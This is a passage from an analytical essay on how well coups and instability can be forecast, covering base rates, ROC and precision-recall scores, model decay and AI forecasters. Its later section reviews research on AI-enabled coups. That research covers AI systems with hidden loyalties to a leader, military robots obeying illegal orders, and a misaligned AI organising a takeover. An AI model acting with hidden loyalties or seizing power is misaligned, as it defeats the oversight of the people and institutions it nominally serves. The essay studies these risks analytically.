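At a base rate of 0.1%, a forecaster who kept the 86% hit rate would have to cut the false alarm rate from 19% to below 0.09% for half of all warnings to be correct. No model of coups or instability described so far comes anywhere near that. Combining indicators is more promising in theory, because each independent indicator multiplies the odds. If five indicators as good as the global model all gave a warning, they would turn odds of 1 to 999 into nearly 2 to 1. But real indicators overlap, as infant mortality and life expectancy do, and five overlapping ones might be little more informative than two.

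The table uses the same two error rates for every setting, but they would probably vary. Among long-established democracies, the model would flag far fewer than 19% of country-years and miss a larger share of the onsets, because it rates their type of regime as safe. The figures are a rough guide to the size of the problem. For AI-driven power concentration, the base rate is unknown, so nobody can say which row of the table applies.

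### Scores that don't depend on a threshold

Hit rates and precision both change with the threshold for issuing a warning, so two models are hard to compare. Forecasters therefore try every threshold and plot the results as a curve.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate. Lowering the warning threshold raises both rates, from zero when no country gets a warning to 100% when every country does. The area under the curve is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen country-year with a coup above a randomly chosen one without. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

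The precision-recall curve plots precision against the hit rate. The area under it is the average-precision score, which Baillie and colleagues used. Random guessing would produce a score equal to only the base rate.

The two areas can give very different impressions of the same skill. Suppose there is one coup among 10 country-years and the model ranks it third. The coup ranks above seven of the nine quiet country-years, so the ROC area is 0.78. An analyst working down the list would reach the coup at the third warning, with a precision of one in three. If there were instead one coup among 100 country-years and the model ranked it 23rd, it would rank above 77 of the 99 quiet ones and the ROC area would still be 0.78. But the analyst would go through 22 false alarms first, and her precision would be about 4%.

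Coup forecasts look much more like the second case. Andreas Beger and Michael Ward published forecasts for 2020 on their forecasting website, Predictive Heuristics, along with random-forest test forecasts for 2010 to 2019. For any coup attempt, the ROC area was 0.81 and the precision-recall area was 0.047. Attempts occurred in 1.2% of country-years, so the precision-recall area is about four times what guessing would score, but it still implies an average of about 20 false alarms for each correct warning.

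Predictive Heuristics' post *Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017*, from an earlier round of their work, reports almost identical scores for 2007 to 2016 and notes that most of the models' positive predictions are non-events. One model for successful coups had a precision-recall area of 0.088 on data up to 2006 and 0.020 on the following decade, and the post attributes part of the drop to coups becoming rarer. Because precision tends to fall with the base rate, precision-recall areas from different periods are not directly comparable.

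Forecasts of democratic decline have much higher precision. V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that rates the world's political systems, sorts countries into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies. In *Varieties of Forecasts*, Morgan, Beger and Glynn (2019) tried to forecast adverse regime transitions, their term for any downward step on this scale, within the next two years. Hungary and Poland were among their motivating examples.

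| Event | Base rate | ROC area | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any coup attempt, one year | 1.2% | 0.81 | 0.047 |
| Successful coup, one year | 0.7% | 0.78 | 0.043 |
| Failed attempt, one year | 0.6% | 0.80 | 0.021 |
| Adverse regime transition, two years | about 4% | 0.85 | 0.45 |

The last row comes from V-Dem's *V-Forecast*, which averages three machine-learning models with more than 400 variables and uses the same test decade. Its ROC area is only slightly higher than the coup models', but its precision-recall area is nearly ten times as high. The higher base rate explains part of this difference. The rest is probably because a country usually gets measurably worse for some time before it changes category, and V-Dem's own indices record the decline, while coup plotters try to hide their preparations.

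That is fairly encouraging for anyone worried about leaders who gradually dismantle the checks on their own power, since this seems easier to foresee than a coup. But a drop of one category can reflect many things besides a self-coup, and a high score across all such drops may not hold for the sudden ones. Djuve's *Forecasting Regime Breakdown* takes a more direct approach, with separate monthly forecasts for different kinds of breakdown, including coups and self-coups.

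### Forecasts made before the event

All the scores so far come from tests in which the researchers already knew the outcomes. Even a careful modeller can let that knowledge influence such a test, as the choice of the global model's predictors shows. Forecasts recorded in advance are better evidence, but few exist for coups.

The best-known success is Thailand, where the army overthrew the government on 22 May 2014. On 8 May, Beger and colleagues had delivered their forecasts for April to September to the Political Instability Task Force. Thailand ranked fourth out of 168 countries, according to Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014), which was published on the day of the coup. A separate list of coup risks by Jay Ulfelder, a co-author of the global model, ranked Thailand tenth for the year.

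The post presented this as a triumph, and a reader asked in the comments what probability the model had given. It was 9%, and Beger replied that this was 50 times the base rate, but he was comparing a six-month forecast with a one-month rate. Over six months the base rate is about 1%, so the forecast put Thailand's risk at roughly nine times that of an average country, which is a useful warning but much less dramatic.

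The reader also suggested judging the whole list of 20 countries, not only Thailand, where a coup happened. A later version of the report, with revised data, allows a rough check. It ranks Thailand fifth at 6%, behind Ukraine at 28%, Bosnia at 19%, Yemen and Egypt. The 20 probabilities add up to about 1.2, so the forecasters should have expected about one irregular leadership change among those countries in six months. The Thai coup fits that. But one event isn't enough to show whether the model was good or lucky, and Thailand was a fairly obvious pick after half a year of mass protests and a coup in 2006.

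The same report gives the model's results for the whole period from 2001 to 2014, including the years the researchers used to build it. At a low threshold, the model caught 22 of 44 leadership changes and raised 2,199 false alarms, about 100 for each hit. At a higher threshold, it raised 77 false alarms but caught only four changes. The data are divided by country and month, which makes events look even rarer than they do in yearly data.

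The team continued forecasting after Thailand, and *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes* (Ward and Beger, 2017) describes its regular six-month forecasts for the Task Force since 2014. During 2015 the team issued new forecasts every month, between five days and two weeks into the period they covered. That is fast for a system that depends on data from most of the world's countries, but any event in the first few days would have come before the warning.

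In *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, Ward and Beger (2017) published forecasts of coup attempts in 161 countries for that year. They gave Burundi the highest probability, at 12%, and put Turkey at 10%, Russia at about 6% and the United States at about 2%. The American figure is high for an old democracy, which they attribute to the country's infant mortality. The models could not account for anything peculiar to the new Trump presidency.

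In a retrospective test using only earlier data, the model ranked Turkey 26th for risk of any coup attempt in 2016, the year of its failed July coup. A warning covering the top fifth of the list, about 32 countries, would have included Turkey, but one covering only the top 20 would have missed it.

A hit rate also depends on which countries a model can score. Ward and Beger had no 2017 forecasts for 34 of the world's 195 states. About 30% of coup attempts since 1960 dropped out of their data, mostly because the World Bank had no income figures for the country. Many of the gaps were in newly independent former colonies in the 1960s and 1970s, where coups were most likely. Published hit rates usually ignore these cases, but someone who needed a warning would count them all as misses.

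CoupCast, which updated its forecasts monthly, was the most sustained public effort. Curtis Bell developed it at One Earth Future, a foundation in Colorado, and its estimates stop in August 2021, the month before soldiers seized power in Guinea. The project moved to the University of Central Florida in December 2021, and Jonathan Powell, of the Powell and Thyne coup list, now directs it from the University of Kentucky. His team planned a relaunch for spring 2025. CoupCast's account of its history includes no tally of hits and false alarms, although several years of monthly forecasts would be the closest thing to a proper live test.

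Forecasters of war have a longer continuous record. The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), from Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), predicts deaths in armed conflict every month, up to three years ahead. PRIO (2025) reports that VIEWS correctly identified six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven of the ten in 2024. This sounds better than the coup record, but identifying the deadliest countries is easier than predicting coups, because most of the deadliest wars in any year were already under way the year before.

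A competition organised by VIEWS shows how hard it is to beat a forecast that recent levels of violence will continue. Researchers submitted models to forecast conflict deaths from July 2024 to June 2025, before anyone knew the outcomes. As of February 2025, PRIO ranked its own benchmark, Conflictology, first for both countries and smaller areas. Conflictology does little more than project each place's recent deaths forward, and a method that relies on the recent past in this way would never have warned of a country's first coup.

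### People and AI systems as forecasters

The RAND Forecasting Initiative relies on human judgement instead of a statistical model, averaging probabilities from a crowd of forecasters. One of its questions was *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa* in the next six months. It was settled in October 2025, when an elite army unit took power in Madagascar. The 69 participants' final average forecast had been 28%. For another six-month window of the same question, the final average was 49%.

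These probabilities are much higher than any model's because the question covers a whole continent. If Africa's 54 states shared the risk equally, a 28% chance of a coup somewhere on the continent would mean about 0.6% for each state. Asking about a large group is a legitimate way to raise the base rate, and it makes the crowd's calibration easier to check. But a diplomat can't tell from the continent-wide forecast which country is at risk.

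AI systems matched the best human forecasters on general questions during 2026. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of bots with a team of professionals on the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in the summer, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, an AI won for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

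ForecastBench, a continuously updated test from the Forecasting Research Institute, supports the same conclusion. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concludes that the two are probably about equal. Epoch AI notes that some of the questions are generated automatically from databases, including ACLED, which records political violence and protest around the world. The ACLED questions are at least close to the subject of coups.

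Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and facing new questions. The objection is fair for ForecastBench, and the institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026. It doesn't affect the Metaculus result, where people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* raises an objection that matters more for early warning, which is that the questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest time horizons. Skill over a few weeks may not extend to the two years that the global model covers.

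A good average score over many topics doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting coups, where a forecaster can score well by saying 1% for every country. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI matches top humans on traditional questions and asks how quickly the skill fades on other kinds, such as conditional ones. Early warning requires answering many conditional questions, such as how the risk of a coup would change if a president dismissed the head of the army.

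Testing an AI system on the coups of the past 50 years wouldn't reliably show how many it could have predicted, because it has probably read about them. *AI forecasting in 2026* treats tests on questions with known answers as suspect for this reason, since information about the outcome so easily leaks in. A statistical model can at least be restricted to data from before a given year, but an AI forecaster has to build its record on events that haven't happened yet, and with two to four coup attempts a year that will take a while.

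### When is a false alarm a mistake?

So far this section has counted every warning without a coup as a false alarm. That shows what a user would experience, but it is a poor test of whether the forecaster was wrong. Ward and Beger point out that ten countries with a 10% risk each should produce one coup attempt on average. If one occurs, the nine quiet countries are consistent with the forecast. Even if all ten stay quiet, the forecast may be sound, since that would happen in about 35% of years if the risks were independent.

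A forecaster's mistakes therefore show up across groups of forecasts. Ward and Beger's probabilities for 2017 added up to about five attempts worldwide, at a time when two to four a year was normal. They admitted that the total was probably too high, because the models were fitted to data from decades with more coups. If the forecasts keep adding up to five and only two or three attempts happen each year, the probabilities are too high, even though nobody can say which warnings were the bad ones. Similarly, the 233 false alarms in the global model's test mean that 93% of its warnings were wrong if each is read as a prediction that a crisis would start, but the warnings were right as a group if each is read as an estimate that the risk was about 7%.

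Some false alarms are wrong only about timing. Of the 77 false alarms that Beger and colleagues counted at their higher threshold, 38 fell within six months of a leadership change. Counting those as correct raises precision from 5% to 52%. Doing the same at the lower threshold raises it only from 1% to 4%, so most of the extra alarms were not that close to a leadership change.

Other alarms point to a real danger that some coup lists leave out. If the police arrest the plotters the night before a planned coup, a warning of that coup counts as a false alarm on Powell and Thyne's list but as a hit on the Cline Center's.

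Warnings that someone acts on are the hardest to score, because a prevented crisis looks the same as a false alarm. Suppose governments had received the 251 warnings in the global model's test at the time and prevented half of the crises that would otherwise have followed. The 18 onsets in the table would then be what remained of 36, and the table would show a precision of 7% when the model's real precision was 14%. The more crises governments prevented, the worse the model would look. No one could have acted on these warnings, because the researchers produced them years later. But people can act on live forecasts, and PRIO cautions that diplomacy and peacebuilding can change the course of a conflict after VIEWS has made its forecast.

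Rulers also respond to danger without a model's warning. Predictive Heuristics suggests that the police held back during the Thai protests partly to avoid giving the army a reason to step in. If that restraint had kept the army out, Thailand would have been counted as another false alarm.

Distinguishing an averted coup from a false alarm requires evidence that plotters existed and that a particular action stopped them. Governments often claim to have such evidence, but they invent some of the plots they announce. A forecaster who counted every announced plot as an averted coup would let the governments she monitors decide which of her warnings were correct.

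## How far ahead warnings come, and how long models stay accurate

Lead time can mean two things. Modellers usually mean the age of the data. For example, a model with a two-year lead uses a country's condition in 2026 to rank its risk for 2028. Officials also want to know how precisely a warning predicts when the event will happen. The Task Force's global model performs well with old data but predicts the timing of events poorly.

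Goldstone and colleagues reran their analysis twice, once with measurements from one year before the onset of instability and once with measurements from four years before, instead of two. The one-year version was slightly more accurate. The four-year version still classified 75% of cases correctly, compared with about 82% for the original, and the coefficients hardly changed.

The drop in accuracy from 82% to 75% weakens a warning more than it seems to. Goldstone and colleagues set the threshold so that the model made the same share of errors among onsets and among stable cases. An accuracy of 82% therefore means a hit rate of 82% and a false alarm rate of 18%, so a warning multiplies the odds of an onset by 82/18, or about 4.6. At 75%, a warning only triples the odds. With onsets in 1.9% of country-years, the number of false alarms for each correct warning rises from about 11 to about 17.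 Many officials would accept the extra false alarms in exchange for two more years of notice.

Old data still work because the predictors change slowly. A country's infant mortality and regime type usually change little in four years. But if a model gives a country nearly the same score four years in a row, forecasters can't use it to identify which of those years is the dangerous one.

Goldstone and colleagues also estimated how long countries took to become unstable after first entering the top tenth of predicted risk. Almost half became unstable within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. In Africa and East Asia, almost 70% did so within five years. Among countries entering any of the top three tenths, only about a quarter became unstable within five years.

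If the risk in each year is *f* and the years are independent, the chance of at least one onset in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

A 50% chance over five years implies an annual risk of about 13%, close to the 11% precision the model achieved for its top tenth in the 1995–2004 test. A country that has just entered the most dangerous group will therefore probably get through any given year.

People tend to underestimate how fast a small risk builds up. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues give the example of a 1% annual chance of nuclear war, which becomes 63% over a century. They scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders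 would change. Over longer forecast periods, accuracy fell faster on topics where specialists had no advantage even at short range.

Tetlock and colleagues admit that the study had small samples and gave forecasters little time to think. They also chose topics that change slowly, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. Coups are more like leader turnover, another topic from the same project. Experts struggled to predict turnover better than a simple extrapolation of the base rate, even one to five years ahead.

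### Slow conditions and fast signals

Slow-changing conditions help a forecaster say where an irregular leadership change might happen, and fast-changing signals help say when. Beger and colleagues sorted about 200 candidate predictors into these two groups by comparing how much each one varied between countries with how much it varied over time within a country. Income, for example, differs greatly between Sweden and Egypt but changes so little from month to month that it produces almost the same forecast every time.

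The distinction comes from research on coups. Beger and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Aaron Belkin and Evan Schofer, which separated a country's underlying vulnerability from the short-term crises that hasten a coup. Belkin and Schofer measured vulnerability by the strength of civil society, the government's legitimacy and the country's history of coups.

Egypt in 2013 is an example of a fast signal. In January the army publicly voiced concern about continuing protests and the threat they posed to President Mohamed Morsi, and in July it removed him. Beger and colleagues built one of their seven models around public statements of this kind. In that model, friendly exchanges within the government were associated with longer survival for the leader, and protests with shorter survival. But the model received less than 1% of the weight in the combined forecast, and armies often complain in public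 without staging a coup.

Fast signals tend to arrive late because the people involved have reasons to hide their intentions. Coup plotters risk arrest, and people who would support a revolution don't want to join one that fails. These supporters stay at home until enough others are in the streets, and then the crowd can grow quickly. Beger and colleagues use this argument, from the economist Timur Kuran, to explain why the revolutions of 1989 and 2011 surprised so many observers.

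Predicting the right month is also harder than predicting the right year. Beger and colleagues tested their combined model on May 2012 to March 2014, a period they had not used to build it. The model had a ROC area of 0.84 when scored by month and 0.96 when scored by year. Both figures are rough, because only eight country-months in the test had a leadership change. The yearly score also overstates how well the model gives early warning, because it combines monthly predictions, some of which used data from later in the same year.

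A forecast can fail to give a usable warning even when its data are very fresh. Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015) reviews the team's forecasts for Yemen in the first half of 2015, which used data up to December 2014. Houthi rebels forced Yemen's president to resign in January 2015, although he later withdrew his resignation. Yemen was not among the four countries at the top of the team's list, which were Burkina Faso (5.8%), Egypt (5.5%), Ukraine (4.4%) and India (3.8%).

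The same forecasts came out late because the team had added data from the 1990s, and the number of events its software extracted from the news varied so much over time that the team had to change the models further. Any signal that counts news reports has this weakness, because the count can rise when coverage improves even if politics stays the same.

### A year ahead from newspaper headlines

*Semantic Similarity Measures in Newspaper Text* (Mayoral, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares headlines by meaning instead of counting keywords. A language model turns each headline into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for headlines with similar meanings. The researchers then measure how close each headline is to a few examples of the event they are looking for. "Army overthrows government" would score highly against "Military seizes power", although the two share no words.

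They applied the method to news from more than 170 countries and looked for coups, leaders evading term limits, and governments weakening the courts. After people checked the likely cases, the researchers added them to existing lists and trained a forecasting model on the longer lists. Each month, the model estimates the risk of each kind of event over the next 12 months.

The ROC curves in Barcelona School of Economics' *Tracking Democratic Erosion in Real Time* measure how well the system recognises events that have already happened, not how well it forecasts them. Vassallo (2026), a co-author of the paper, gives figures for the forecasts in a set of lecture slides, *Forecasting and Nowcasting with Text as Data*. The test runs from January 2010 to March 2025 and uses only earlier data at each point.

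| Event within 12 months | ROC area | ROC area, "hard" cases | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Term-limit evasion | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| Weakened courts | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Any of the three | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.29 |

*The last row comes from a separate test with slightly different data.*

The ROC area for coups is no better than the 0.81 of Beger and Ward's forecasts for 2010 to 2019. Average precision is about twice as high as theirs, but that score depends on the base rate, and the two teams used different lists of coups. The comparison doesn't clearly show that reading headlines has made coups easier to forecast a year ahead.

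Combining the three events raises average precision to 0.29, while the ROC area stays about the same, so most of the gain probably comes from the combined event being more common. The combined forecast might be more useful to someone who wants to know whether a government is about to lose some constitutional check, though it doesn't identify which one.

The slides don't define the "hard" cases, but they are probably countries with no recent event of the same kind, which is how two of the co-authors used the word in earlier work on war. If so, the model ranks coup risk as well in countries without a recent coup as it does overall, which is encouraging for anyone trying to foresee a first case. For weakened courts, however, the ROC area falls from 0.78 overall to 0.68 in the hard cases.

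The news seems to give weeks of notice. Vassallo plots how closely headlines resemble the coup examples in the eight weeks before and after a coup. The score begins to rise before the coup and rises sharply afterwards. Most of the model's skill at longer range probably comes from its slower-changing inputs, which include V-Dem's ratings, World Bank data and each country's history of similar events.

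### Levels or rapid changes?

Four master's students at the London School of Economics argue in *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?* that sudden deterioration predicts coups better than long-standing weakness. They use data on 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. If they are right, warnings could be much more precise about timing.

The students' detailed results support this only in part. Falling democratic competition is strongly associated with a higher risk. But their best predictor, more than six times as important as the next, is the military's influence in government, which usually lasts for years. A coup in the past five years, another slow-changing condition, is associated with a predicted risk about 10 percentage points higher. Corruption is a strong predictor when they measure it over several years, but its short-term change is useless. The article also includes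 no hit rates or false alarm rates for levels and changes, so readers can't tell how much better the changes did. Gassebner and colleagues provide stronger evidence for fast signals. They found that government crises predict coups even when they compare each country only with itself.

The students' models completely missed the attacks on the US Capitol in January 2021 and on Brazil's government buildings in January 2023. The students call this a boundary on the framework's scope, since models based on structural conditions can't detect crises that come from political rhetoric or the erosion of electoral norms. That is a fair description, but it is a serious limitation for anyone worried about power in large democracies. Neither attack would count as a coup attempt under Powell and Thyne's definition, so a model trained on their list would have had little basis for predicting either.

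Haiti is the students' example of a success. Early in 2024 their model gave the country a coup probability of about 0.3, which they considered fairly low. They then calculated a z-score,

*z* = (current risk − the country's average risk) / standard deviation of its past risk,

and got 1.57, meaning that Haiti's risk was well above its own normal level. A coup followed within weeks, by their account. They presumably mean the fall of Prime Minister Ariel Henry, who agreed to resign in March after armed gangs had kept him out of the country. Powell and Thyne's rules would exclude that too, because the gangs were not part of the state.

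This is only an anecdote. If risks followed a bell curve, about 6% of countries, or about nine of the 150, would have a z-score above 1.57 at any time. The students don't say how many other countries scored that high without having a coup. A true probability of 30% would also be an extraordinarily high coup risk, so their model's probabilities can't be read as frequencies.

### The decline of the global model

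Models also lose accuracy over time. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that the global model, which had predicted 86% of onsets in its original test, performed relatively poorly in more recent years.

If the model's hit rate fell to 50% while its warnings still covered the top fifth of countries, a warning would multiply the odds of an onset by about 2.6 instead of 4.5. Each correct warning would come with about 23 false alarms instead of 13.

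Some of the decline could be luck, because a decade has only about 20 onsets. A model with a true hit rate of 75% would catch at least 18 out of 21 onsets about one time in five. It would then probably do worse in the next decade even if nothing in the world had changed.

Bowlsby and colleagues found that another possible explanation, the Arab uprisings, doesn't fully account for the decline. The uprisings began in late 2010 and brought instability to autocracies, and full autocracies are rated as safe in the global model. The researchers conclude that the causes of instability change over time.

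They also found that the model's accuracy varied a good deal over time and peaked in 1995–2004, the decade that Goldstone and colleagues used for their test. The peak is suspicious because Goldstone and colleagues had already used most of that decade's onsets to choose the four predictors. Choosing predictors this way can inflate a score considerably. If a researcher tested 20 models, each with a true hit rate of 65%, on the same 21 onsets, chance alone would typically move each score by about 10 points in either direction. If the models' errors were unrelated, the best of the 20 would probably score around 85%, and its hit rate would fall back to about 65% in the next decade.

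Selection of the predictors probably doesn't explain all of the fall in accuracy either. Only about a sixth of the onsets that Goldstone and colleagues used to choose their predictors came from the test decade, so their choice should have raised the model's measured accuracy in earlier decades too, yet its accuracy was lower then. What leads to instability probably did change, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the fall that explains.

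Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems in two other models, so the decline is not limited to the Task Force's definitions or its four predictors. One model, by Jay Ulfelder and Erica Chenoweth, who also co-wrote the critique, predicts nonviolent uprisings. The other, by Håvard Hegre and colleagues, who used it in 2013 to forecast as far ahead as 2050, predicts the onset and continuation of armed conflict.

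Goldstone and colleagues had checked whether their model worked in different places. When they used only cases from sub-Saharan Africa, its accuracy was about 85%, higher than for the world as a whole. That was a sensible check, but it could not show whether the model would stay accurate over time. Bowlsby and colleagues also warn against treating predictive success as evidence for a theory. If factional politics predicted instability very well in one decade and much less well in the next, the first result is weak evidence that factionalism is the main cause.

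### Predictors from before a large change

The global model became less accurate even while people still seized power in familiar ways, with soldiers, rebels or crowds. A technology that changed how people seize power could make the model's predictors obsolete faster, and the model would still produce rankings of countries with no sign that they had become less reliable. A hit rate published before such a change is better read as an upper limit on later accuracy than as an estimate of it.

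Refitting the model would help only slowly. With about two onsets a year, a decade of new data adds roughly 20 events to the 117 that Goldstone and colleagues started with, so the coefficients would still mostly reflect the old pattern. A forecaster could drop the old data, but 20 events are too few to estimate even a four-predictor model with any confidence. Models that use fast signals, such as headlines or protests, have the same problem because they learn which signals matter from past crises.

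Noticing that a model has failed takes less time than repairing it. A forecaster could check the model against the next six onsets, which would take about three years. A model that still catches 86% of onsets has only about a 4% chance of missing three or more of the six, while one whose hit rate has dropped to 50% has about a 66% chance. But someone watching for AI-driven power concentration has no onsets to count, so they couldn't tell this way whether their model had stopped working.

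## How AI could change what a seizure of power requires

About half of all coup attempts fail. To find out why, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 attempts from 1950 to 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. His book *Seizing Power* (2014) treats a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Older accounts treated a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as an election among officers, which the more popular side wins.

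Suppose an officer gains 2 points from joining a coup that succeeds and loses 8 from joining one that fails. If she stays loyal, she loses 2 when the coup succeeds and nothing when it fails. If *p* is her estimate of the chance of success, she joins when

2*p* − 8(1 − *p*) > −2*p*,

which means when *p* is above two-thirds. Her opinion of the president doesn't appear in the formula. If every officer puts the chance at 50%, they all stay loyal and the coup fails, even if all of them wanted it to succeed. If a broadcast convinces them that the chance is 80%, they all join, even if all of them preferred the old government.

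This is why plotters rush to the radio station. According to Singh, they do best to announce that the coup has already succeeded and say little about its aims. Generals succeed more often than junior officers because they have more control over what their colleagues hear. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, researcher Tom Davidson describes how a tenth of an army might win if the rest don't know that most of their colleagues still back the government.

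In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, the historian Danny Orbach (2017) accepts most of this but thinks Singh dismisses ideology and civilians too quickly. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Japan in February 1936, some undecided officers seemed ready to join a revolt until the emperor ordered the army to crush it. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters broadcast to the nation from a captured television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. On either account, plotters depend on people who can refuse to cooperate.

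### How AI could replace the people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this dependence. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The argument is about AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, which would outperform the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking.

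One danger is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, which gives him a respectable reason to ask for military robots that follow his orders. Davidson suggests that this might be completely legal under current US law. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the army trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state but doesn't specify which takes priority. Some of these robots would carry out illegal orders that a human soldier could refuse.

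AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while advancing someone else's interests. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI developers would be best placed to arrange this, especially once AI had replaced the employees who might notice. In 2025 it judged that such deception was still basic and easy to discover. Whether it stays easy to discover depends on whether outside auditors have tools and access as good as the developer's.

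Third, a few people could gain exclusive access to decisive capabilities. Developers already use their models internally for months before releasing them, and a chief executive or a president might demand an unrestricted version that nobody else can use. This could threaten a government even if its army had not automated anything. The group could design and build weapons without a large workforce that might raise the alarm. Or, if officers had come to rely on one AI system for advice, whoever controlled the system could use it to tell them all at once that the coup had already succeeded, as plotters have done by seizing a radio station.

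These dangers reinforce one another. A leader with exclusive access to a very capable AI adviser could ask it how to get AI systems loyal to the leader into the army, and a developer could use an openly obedient AI workforce to build hidden loyalties into later models.

In the coordination game, a machine that simply follows orders doesn't estimate *p*, so the plotters don't have to change its expectations. They also wouldn't need to control every machine. Davidson points out that controlling 10% of an automated force would be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

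Needing fewer people also makes a plot easier to hide. Suppose each recruit independently has a 3% chance of informing the authorities. A plot with 100 recruits would stay secret about 5% of the time, while one with five recruits would stay secret about 86% of the time. Forecasters would lose many of the signs they look for today, such as discontented officers and rumours in the press.

AI might matter even more after the seizure. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that had to hand back power because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. Stead and Hobbs note in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that rulers have always relied on a coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them. A ruler with loyal AI systems could dismiss this coalition, and strikes would no longer put pressure on the ruler if machines did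 the work.

All of this is theory, supported by scenarios. Automation could also make coups harder. Forethought recommends training military AI to refuse unlawful orders, and a force that did so reliably would be harder to recruit for a coup than a human one, because plotters could not win it over by broadcasting that everyone else had switched sides. The effect on coup risk therefore depends largely on who decides which orders the machines obey.

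### Objections to the theory

Institutions may change too slowly for any of this to happen soon. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organisations than by AI's capabilities. Armies, for example, usually take years to buy, test and trust new equipment. Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research by itself, because expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced in their first tests. If AI can't yet do such research, no developer is about to pull far ahead of its rivals by automating its own.

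However, slow institutions can also be slow to defend themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this with a scenario in which the past century's technological change happens while everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. A parliament that took three years to pass a law on military AI could similarly fall behind the technology. Forethought adds that war or the threat of it could rush an army into automating before it had proper safeguards.

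The objection that change will be slow is strong against scenarios that need a largely automated army, but weaker against exclusive access, which requires a change in only one organisation. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace, early warning also becomes easier, because a slow transfer of military jobs to machines would be visible for years.

A related objection is that AI cannot replace a bureaucracy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that AI doesn't promise a government without people, and that the future will be much messier than visions of all-powerful machines suggest. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) also stresses how much officials fight among themselves, but warns that algorithms could remove this internal resistance, on which a liberal state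 depends. Both could be right, because a government run largely by AI might work badly and still obey its leader, and an aspiring autocrat might accept that trade.

Power might also stay distributed. *Extreme power concentration*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, accepts that competition could put equally good AI in many hands and that today's powerful people would fight hard to keep their position. It still considers the risk high enough to rank among the world's most pressing problems, though it gives no probability.

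Some researchers think AI itself is more likely than people to seize power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an "extinction doctrine", whose supporters expect superintelligent AI soon and fear that people will lose control of it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover to the Chilean coup of 1973. President Salvador Allende's coalition had gained votes six months earlier, but he could do little once the army turned against him. The paper suggests that a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers didn't intend, might organise something similar remotely and with few detectable signs.

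80,000 Hours ranks AI takeover as a more pressing problem than a human seizure of power, but notes that some of the same conditions would help human plotters. Forethought describes how the two could happen in sequence, with a leader seizing power using AI that only seemed loyal, then losing it to the AI. Fear of this might deter some plotters, but only if they could tell that their systems were unreliable. Davidson argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that a human usurper might do more harm, but this doesn't affect which is more likely.

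Nobody has data that could settle whether people using AI or AI systems themselves are more likely to seize power. A forecaster of human seizures doesn't need to settle this, because powerful AI that few people can check is dangerous in both cases, and many of the same warning signs would therefore apply.

### What would count as the event?

Forecasters need an event defined clearly enough that two people, working separately from the same records, would agree on whether it happened. Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration as a scenario in which AI lets one actor or a small group gain enough power to "severely disempower a majority of people". The disempowerment must also become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. This describes well what people fear, but anyone classifying real cases would have to decide what counts as severe, which population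 the majority belongs to, and whether a future reversal is possible.

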